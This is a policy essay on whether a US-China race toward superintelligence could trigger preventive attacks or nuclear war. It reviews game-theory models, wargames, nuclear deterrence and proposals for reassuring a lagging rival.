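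Suppose the rival's success would deprive the leading state of a tenth of the value of its independence, and that an attack fails one time in five. By the earlier calculation, attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of general war is below about 3 percent. With the same odds of failure, a lagging state that expected subjugation with 60 percent probability would accept up to a 17 percent chance of general war. The leading state would therefore attack only if it were confident of avoiding nuclear war, and a new AI capability might give it that confidence, rightly or wrongly.

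The lagging state would then have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons against a rival that had attacked its territory and might be able to disarm it. It would have a much better claim to self-defense than a state that had fired first at a data center. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it, so attacks by the leading state and by the lagging state may both be improbable, even if one is likelier than the other.

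### Whether the case for racing is also a case for war

Katzke and Futerman seem much more alarmed. They are responding to proposals for an American Manhattan Project for AI, such as the one the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made to Congress in 2024. They ask what would follow if supporters of such a project were right about superintelligence, without arguing that those supporters are right.

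The case for racing assumes that superintelligence will give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. An American and a Chinese official who accept both assumptions will each conclude that their country cannot let the other win. American AI executives have given the Chinese official some evidence for that conclusion. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", which to Russians is the year their country fell apart.

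Attacking the United States could bring the nuclear destruction that the attacker wants to avoid, but Katzke and Futerman argue that a limited attack might lead only to a limited war. The attacker could use hacking, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, and the United States would have its own reasons not to escalate. If the attack could remove the American lead, the attacker might prefer the risk of retaliation to permanent insecurity. Katzke and Futerman add that non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because those options seem less likely to provoke a full-scale response.

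This is the weakest step in their argument. An attack on enough sites to erase the lead would probably not look limited, as the earlier ten-site example showed. A rival that does not foresee the sudden jump in capability would also have no time to attack. The rival would almost certainly notice a project of that size, but the buildings and power lines look much the same whether a company is building superintelligence or selling chatbots. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which is hard to believe when the same companies do both.

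Katzke and Futerman disagree with RAND's Burdette and Demelash less than it seems, because they estimate different things. Burdette and Demelash estimate how likely war is overall, while Katzke and Futerman estimate how dangerous a race would be if the assumptions behind it were true. Those assumptions closely match the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash think would most raise the odds of attack. RAND's overall judgement is therefore not very reassuring for someone who thinks superintelligence will be decisive, since it partly reflects the chance that leaders will never be convinced of this.

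### If the deterrent were in doubt

An AI race could also become a nuclear crisis without an attack on an AI project. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider what a state might do with its nuclear weapons if it feared that AI would neutralise them. They are unsure whether AI could do so, partly because nuclear weapons are simple, old-fashioned and not connected to networks, but they expect governments to take dangerous precautions if the threat seems real.

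A government could delegate the authority to launch, as Eisenhower did. It could build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless it receives a coded message at regular intervals. Or it could hide a large stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate it there, hoping that fear of nuclear winter would deter everyone. Even a perfect missile defence could not counter that last threat, because it needs no missiles.

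The dead hand would be much more dangerous than the Soviet Perimeter system, which required officers in a bunker to make the final decision. If the coded message were due once a day and had a one-in-100,000 chance of accidentally failing to arrive, the chance of an accidental launch over ten years would be about 3.6 percent. A rival that jammed communications for some other reason could also set it off. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal particularly to weaker states that are losing ground. They worry that AI short of superintelligence could miss things people grasp intuitively, and that adversaries could manipulate it.

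Goldstein and Salib think the outcome would be very different if nuclear deterrence survived. A United States that lost the AI race could still protect its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The winner might start more proxy wars and win most of them, but all-out nuclear war would not necessarily become more likely. This is a useful corrective to the idea that whoever gets AGI first will rule the world. But a lagging state might not know whether deterrence would survive, and a cautious general would prepare for the possibility that it wouldn't.

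Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race is dangerous partly because it would leave governments less time to reach agreements or calm a crisis. Autonomous weapons could attack command centres especially fast. Governments might be able to manage this and other dangers through negotiation, but they would probably give such work a lower priority in a race.

Overconfidence could be as dangerous as fear. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had penetrated its systems. If the rival expected to win because of this access, and the state expected to win because it didn't know about the intrusion, neither would have much reason to back down.

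### Mathematical models of the race

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off cooperating. In this game, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both states choose sabotage. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* also applies the prisoner's dilemma to the race.

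Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps players to cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. The standard condition shows how this protection can fail. Let T be the payoff from cheating a cooperative rival, R the payoff when both cooperate, and P the payoff when both cheat. If cheating once ends cooperation for good, players keep cooperating only when

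δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

where δ is how much they value the next round relative to the current one. Take T = 4, R = 3 and P = 1, numbers chosen only for illustration. Players then need a δ of at least 0.33. If a wonder weapon raises T to 10, they need at least 0.78. A breakthrough that might end the contest also lowers δ, because there may be no next round in which to punish anyone.

In Root's last extension, the accumulating risks of misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems can make cooperation possible again. Katzke and Futerman include such dangers in their model from the start, so they call the race a trust dilemma, in which a state prefers restraint as long as its rival also shows restraint.

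Suppose, for illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, mutual racing 1, and restraint while the rival races 0. If racing while the rival holds back is worth 4, a state should always race. If it is worth only 2, because the winner risks war and loss of control, a state should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. The disagreement is about whether winning alone is better than nobody winning, and game theory cannot settle that.

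*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts an AGI race with a nuclear standoff. A state considering a nuclear first strike gains V if the strike disarms its enemy, which has probability π, and suffers damage D from retaliation if it doesn't. There is also a fixed cost I. Striking pays only if V exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

With I = 1 and D = 100, the gain must exceed 910 if the strike has a one-in-ten chance of success, 102 if it has an even chance, and about 12 if it has a nine-in-ten chance. Greater damage from retaliation raises the threshold. In the paper's AGI race, the size of the possible disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy a dangerous system, because a state that waits leaves the opportunity to its rival without making a global catastrophe less likely.

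The contrast explains why fear alone might not slow a race. But it assumes that nobody can credibly threaten to retaliate against a state for racing, and a lagging state with nuclear weapons might try to do so. Such a threat could provide some of the missing deterrence but also create a danger of nuclear war.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause. One of the three possible outcomes is a "safe loss", in which a state loses the race but remains safe. The downsides of racing can also outweigh the benefits of winning. A large lead may put a state in a strong enough position to pause, while the state behind is tempted to cut corners. The states in the model cannot attack each other, so it can't be used to estimate the risk of war, but a state that expects to remain safe after losing has little reason to start one.

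### What happens when people play the race

The most extensive game-based evidence comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game in which participants act as governments and technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. An independent expert questioned the three senior facilitators about the patterns they had seen.

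In these games, players often split into an American bloc and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc then used military action to stop the winner from deploying radically transformative AI. Players sometimes used force over Taiwan earlier in the game, but this did not usually decide the outcome. Cutting chip supplies slowed AI development without stopping it. Theft of models or research secrets was one of the most common events. The facilitators say the games made them considerably more worried about a real war over AI.

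The military attacks in the game contrast with RAND's view that a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly than to prevent one. The game's design may explain much of the difference. Players know that transformative AI is coming because the game is about it, whereas real leaders would first have to be convinced. Players also know that the game will end in a few hours. A losing team has no future to protect after the last turn, so it has very little to lose by making a desperate attack.

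Another problem with the games is that American players seem unlikely to imitate the Chinese leadership reliably. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that Americans had trouble even switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

RAND has run a more specific exercise in which participants play American officials. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of its scenario, Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for help. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, and the participants recommend what the president should do.

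Participants who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first favoured a more aggressive response, even if this meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Their view of this advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that could destabilise a crisis with China. Those who worried more about AI safety were more willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. These results fit RAND's theory that beliefs about AGI drive the risk of attack, but do not prove it. Participants already held their beliefs before taking part, and people who already favour tough policies may more easily accept the case for a decisive advantage.

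Small changes in design can also produce odd results. An article in War on the Rocks describes a border crisis between two simulated nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. In the first version, they avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. The designers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons to raise the stakes, and the states again avoided war, but without any demonstrations. This result is not enough to conclude that tactical weapons calm a crisis.

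Even a long series of games would provide little evidence about the likelihood of rare events. If an event never happened in six independent games, its true chance per game could still be as high as 39 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 43 games without it, the limit would be about 7 percent, which is still very high for nuclear war. Games that share rules and facilitators also aren't really independent. Girven, writing about RAND's exercises, says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". A single game may be enough to reveal, for example, that officials have no way to check a company's claim to have built AGI.

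### Four assumptions behind the disagreement

The main studies differ mostly in what they assume about leaders' beliefs, the usefulness of an attack and the consequences of losing.

| Study | Do leaders believe in decisive AI? | Would an attack work? | Does losing mean subjugation? | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burdette and Demelash | Perhaps; the odds of war rise if they do | Depends on how concentrated the project is | Only if the shift is decisive and the rival hostile | War unlikely |
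| Katzke and Futerman | Yes, by assumption | Perhaps, before the project is finished | Yes, by assumption | Racing brings a serious risk of war |
| Goldstein and Salib | They will respond if their arsenals seem threatened | Not considered | Only if nuclear deterrence fails | Great danger if deterrence is in doubt |
| Rendall and colleagues | Probably not without strong evidence | Doubtful | Possibly | Attack doubtful, but states might accept nuclear risk as in 1962 |

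Leaders' belief that a rival is close to a decisive advantage is the assumption most likely to change quickly. In an invented example, a leader who is convinced of this has a 20 percent chance of attacking, and an unconvinced leader has a 0.5 percent chance. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the leader is convinced, the overall chance of attack is about 2.5 percent. If that rises to one in two, the chance of attack is about 10 percent. A judgement made in 2025 that war was unlikely could become outdated even if it was right at the time. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to be sceptical, but they also quote President Trump as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This is a slogan rather than a considered belief about superintelligence, but a Chinese planner might not rely on that distinction.

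Clark worries that people who advise governments could make leaders more willing to attack by convincing them that AI will be powerful. Keeping leaders ignorant seems worse, because if they learned how powerful AI would be only at the end, they would have the same reasons to attack and much less time to find an alternative.

A state's response also depends on whether it can see how far ahead its rival is. The officials in Two Moonshots were given a budget and a deadline for China's project, and still had to debate whether its timeline was believable. A real government would probably know less. If it could see that its rival was only slightly ahead, it might relax and try to catch up. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that spying could make any lead short-lived. A state that expected to steal its rival's next model would have little reason to bomb the data center used to train it.

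Estimates of whether an attack would work are mostly guesses. One of the few published numbers that rests partly on such a guess is Delaney's 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, which is not a forecast of nuclear war. Lowering all three judgements behind the estimate by ten percentage points changes it to 9 percent, and raising them by the same amount changes it to 28 percent.

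The last assumption, that the loser will be subjugated, does the most to make a desperate attack seem reasonable, and it is also the one a leading state can address. After running their games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the AI race, especially if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. They came to see guarantees for both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical to a good outcome. Any such guarantee would face the commitment problem Powell describes.

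## Proposals to reassure a nuclear-armed rival that is falling behind

The most detailed proposal for such a guarantee is *Demonstrating Restraint*. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. They call such use "trampling". Their proposal would let the United States keep its lead, unlike plans to balance AI capabilities between countries or to stop building superintelligence. The motive is self-interest, since a rival that expects to survive has less reason to start a preventive war.

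### Why a promise may not hold

Patell and Guest divide Powell's commitment problem into two parts. One of them, the "power shift problem", is that a promise made now may not bind a country that later becomes much stronger. The United States keeps many of its promises partly because it needs allies and trade, and it might need them much less if it had a decisive advantage.

The "type shift problem" is that intentions can change, especially once dominance is within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so even a long record of moderation is weak evidence of how one would use it.

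The paper's appendices contain a simple model of this. In it, a government that breaks its promise gains V from dominating its rival and incurs a penalty m, such as a damaged reputation or forfeited assets. It keeps the promise only if m is at least V.

Suppose, for illustration, that dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and that the penalty for breaking the promise would be 30. The government would gain 70 by breaking it. The rival can work this out, so the promise does not reassure it. A penalty of 100 would be enough, but only if the value of dominance did not rise. If AI made the American economy ten times larger and dominance became worth 1,000, the government would gain 900 by breaking the promise.

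A peaceful government would keep the promise whatever the penalty for breaking it, because it doesn't want to dominate anyone. But it might not stay peaceful. The rival should hold off from fighting only if the chance that the government turns aggressive is no more than the harm from fighting now divided by the harm from being dominated. If being dominated would be five times as bad as fighting, the limit is 20 percent. Officials in Beijing could think a single American election carries a higher risk than that.

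### Signals that cost something

Theorists of signalling look for actions that a government with bad intentions would be unwilling to copy. Mobilizing troops shows resolve, for example, because a bluffing government might not want to pay for it. Reassurance is harder because peaceful and aggressive governments both want to avoid an attack before their AI is ready, and the aggressive one has more to gain from avoiding it. It will therefore make any sacrifice that a peaceful government would make.

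Patell and Guest expect little reassurance from costs that a government pays whether or not it keeps its promise, because these costs don't make breaking the promise less attractive. They can be sunk costs, paid immediately, or installment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base.

"Tying hands" means arranging to suffer later if one breaks a promise, usually by making the promise in public. But American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, especially if the United States benefited, and other countries might be unable to punish a dominant power.

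"Reducible costs" are costs that a government pays first and recovers by behaving well. For example, the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked its rival, the host could destroy the chips. The chips would serve as a deposit, and nobody would have to decide when to return it. But the deposit would have to be enormous to outweigh the value of dominance. The host would also have to act before the United States seized the chips, and it might be too frightened to do so.

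### Taking away the option

A government could instead make an attack impossible, an approach Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons, or that refuse to design them no matter who asks. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can often cheaply stop it from refusing. The rival would have to be sure that the systems it knew about were safe and that there were no secret ones. The guarantee would also have to cover each system's successors, as well as ordinary scientific discoveries that someone could turn into weapons.

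"Active shields" would be weapons that work only in defense. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering the rival's airspace. The rival would want proof that nobody could remove this mechanism and that most of the American arsenal had it. Another option is a switch that cuts power to military data centers if sensors detect an American first strike. It would resemble the "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which automatically restored United Nations sanctions after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. An enemy that could fake the sensors' signal could turn off those data centers at any time.

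Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such devices today, and are not sure it should. They also suggest more ordinary steps, such as regular diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave.

Giving Congress more control over first strikes could also help, but the wording of the law would matter. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered an attack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

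None of these steps would stop a determined president, though several together might make a hostile plan harder to carry out or keep secret. Some could backfire. For example, requiring more disclosure to Congress about secret AI weapons might lead a rival to think such weapons were close.

### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

Reassurance doesn't have to be perfect if the rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States is about to get one. The table applies this to the earlier calculation, assuming a one-in-ten chance that attacking leads to general war. It shows the highest probability the rival could assign to hostile American intent and still prefer to wait.

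| Rival's estimate that the United States will gain a decisive advantage | If an attack always works | If an attack fails half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 30% | 55% |
| 64% (80% sure it is possible and, if so, 80% sure it is coming) | 47% | 85% |
| 25% (50% sure of each) | Always waits | Always waits |

A rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive AI advantage needs strong evidence of American good intentions. A rival that puts the chance at 25 percent should wait, even if it is sure that the United States is hostile. The American promise also doesn't have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

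Reassurance would work best early, when governments see the least need for it. Changes to law, weapons and inspections take years, but the rival's doubts about whether the leader's advantage is decisive could disappear within weeks of an obvious breakthrough.

### Preparing to survive the transition

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller put less weight on promises. Their AGI Rideout strategy calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy, which they describe as a plan neither to win the race nor to slow it, aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever path development takes, and to keep options open afterwards.

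Mazarr makes a similar proposal, called Resilient Equilibrium. It combines restraint, better intelligence about rivals' AI, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience. The United States would disperse and protect its data centers, strengthen its cybersecurity and prepare essential services to operate through disruption. The United States and China would also formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, whereas MAIM, the sabotage proposal, relies on the threat of such attacks.

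Patell and Guest want the leading state to promise not to trample its rival. A mutual promise to leave AI projects alone would instead mostly restrict the lagging state, which has more reason to attack one. China would be giving up a possible way to stop American superintelligence, so it would presumably want an American promise of restraint in return.

Resilience mainly raises f, the chance that an attack fails. It does not make the lagging state's leaders feel safer, and like failed sabotage, it could push them toward nuclear threats. Weapons built to counter a rival's AI could also frighten that rival, particularly if they included missile defences or tools for breaking into its networks.

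Mazarr worries less about this because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to improve some fields much sooner than others. Discoveries would still need testing, and factories would need time to produce new weapons. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual, with wide use of AI mattering as much as having the best model. He accepts that one profound threshold could change this. A sudden jump would severely test his strategy, which suits a slow race.

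### Leaving the rival's deterrent alone

The leading state could also reassure its rival by not threatening the rival's ability to retaliate. In Patell and Guest's model, a nuclear arsenal that can survive a first strike works like a very large penalty for aggression, which the lagging state can impose without relying on American voters or a country holding American chips.

Secure second-strike forces are the most credible reassurance available because China can build more submarines and hide its launchers better without trusting the United States. The United States could help by limiting the number of interceptors it puts in orbit, which other countries could at least partly check. It could also promise not to break into China's nuclear command network, but China would have difficulty checking that.

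A secure deterrent would not protect China from economic domination or foreign influence, but it would remove the more dangerous of its fears.

American policy is moving the other way. In January 2025 President Trump announced Golden Dome, a large expansion of air and missile defences. Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026) reports that at a summit in May 2026 the two leaders said its ground- and space-based interceptors threatened strategic stability. They had their own reasons to criticise it, but a state that already fears American AI is unlikely to ignore a missile shield. Elbridge Colby's remark in August that neither the United States nor China could dominate the other would be more convincing if the United States also limited its interceptors.

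### Arms control after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep the main limits for another year if the United States did the same and avoided steps that would upset the balance of deterrence (the text is in PIR Center's *Chapter 2. Nuclear Weapons*). Trump did not respond, according to Gulf Today.

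The treaty's end makes a disarming strike slightly easier to imagine, because the United States no longer faces a legal limit on how many warheads it can deploy. This also affects China, although China was never a party to the treaty. Another year of limits would have made American forces more predictable for that year, though it would not have settled Russian or Chinese fears about AI.

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, finds that nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence instead of cooperation. In May 2026 a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement. The centre doubts that Cold War arms control can work among three major nuclear powers, and sees more promise in small agreements about AI and nuclear weapons. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could stay useful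 for years. This argument is plausible for command systems, but less so for an AI lead that depends on software.

The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen in November is less relevant than it looks. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", words that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted in 1985 and five nuclear powers repeated in the *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (White House, 2022). Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that 52 days after the P5 statement, Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use.

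The leaders announced no negotiations on reducing their arsenals. China has long rejected three-way talks with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. *Why the world faces a new nuclear arms race* (Eyal, 2026) notes that all three countries are still upgrading and expanding their forces. According to The Korea Times, Trump said he and Xi agreed that it was good to have guardrails for AI, but the remark is too vague to show what those guardrails would be.

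The declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war would do little to calm a state losing an AI race. Such a state would fear that technology was about to make the declaration false by enabling its rival to win. A promise not to seek that ability would be much more useful.

### Human control over launch

In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Perry World House notes that governments find it easy to disavow letting an AI decide to launch, but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

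A binding commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear launches could reduce the risk of an accident, but it would not make a lagging state less afraid of subjugation. That state might also be the most tempted to break the commitment by building a "dead hand" that launches automatically. Its leaders would be more likely to keep humans in control if they were confident that their submarines and communications would survive an attack.

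### Limits proposed by the companies

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

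A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity as the shared measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. On average, a model with a perplexity of eight is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

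A limit on AI capabilities that everyone observed could reassure a lagging state more than a promise about how the United States would use its AI, because it would restrict what the AI can do. It would also give the rival time to catch up. If American companies stopped at the limit for a year while Chinese companies kept their pace, the present gap of roughly four to nine months would close.

However, OpenAI proposed a limit relative to people rather than other countries, so an American company could stay within it and still be well ahead of China. Perplexity also doesn't measure a model's ability to find submarines or break into a command network. Chinese officials could not measure a model that an American company kept secret, and they would want to know whether the US government was bound by the same limit. The OpenAI post describes a growing national stake in having the most capable systems,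 which a Chinese planner might take as a reason to expect exceptions.

### Whether restraint gives too much away

Many American officials would object that the United States should not give up an advantage it has worked to gain. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, which argues for restraint, quotes the claim in the Trump administration's national security strategy that AI "will decide the future of military power". Peter Quaranto's *Rethinking the AI Arms Race* notes that in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". A government that holds these views will not readily give up its best weapons to reassure China.

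The administration's own defence strategy is more conciliatory and describes "a decent peace" with China as possible, on terms that favour Americans but that China can accept. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a hawkish American think tank, says that claim has no substance. It argues that China wants to overturn the existing order, so reassurance would not change China's aims and could leave the United States weaker.

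Patell and Guest reply that restraint is meant to benefit the United States by making a disastrous war less likely. Restraint requires only that Americans value avoiding such a war more than keeping the ability to destroy a rival's independence. They note that at times during the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

The trade can be worthwhile even if the risk of war is small. In the earlier calculation, general war was worth 3 less than continued independence. If reassurance cut the chance of general war from 5 percent to 2 percent, it would be worth 0.09, or 9 percent of the value of independence. The loss from a cap on interceptors would probably be smaller than that, but the loss from a rule that stopped American AI from doing any research with military uses might be much larger, because the rule would also block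 new medicines and defences.

The objection is therefore strongest against the measures most likely to convince a rival. A speech would carry almost no risk but persuade almost nobody, while a lock on most of the American arsenal would be very persuasive but could leave the country defenceless if it failed. Patell and Guest also worry that rivals could exploit the American ability to make commitments by demanding unreasonable ones. They would limit the commitments to demands such as respect for sovereignty, and they leave open how China could make similar promises in return. Without such promises from China, a president would have trouble defending even a modest concession to Congress.
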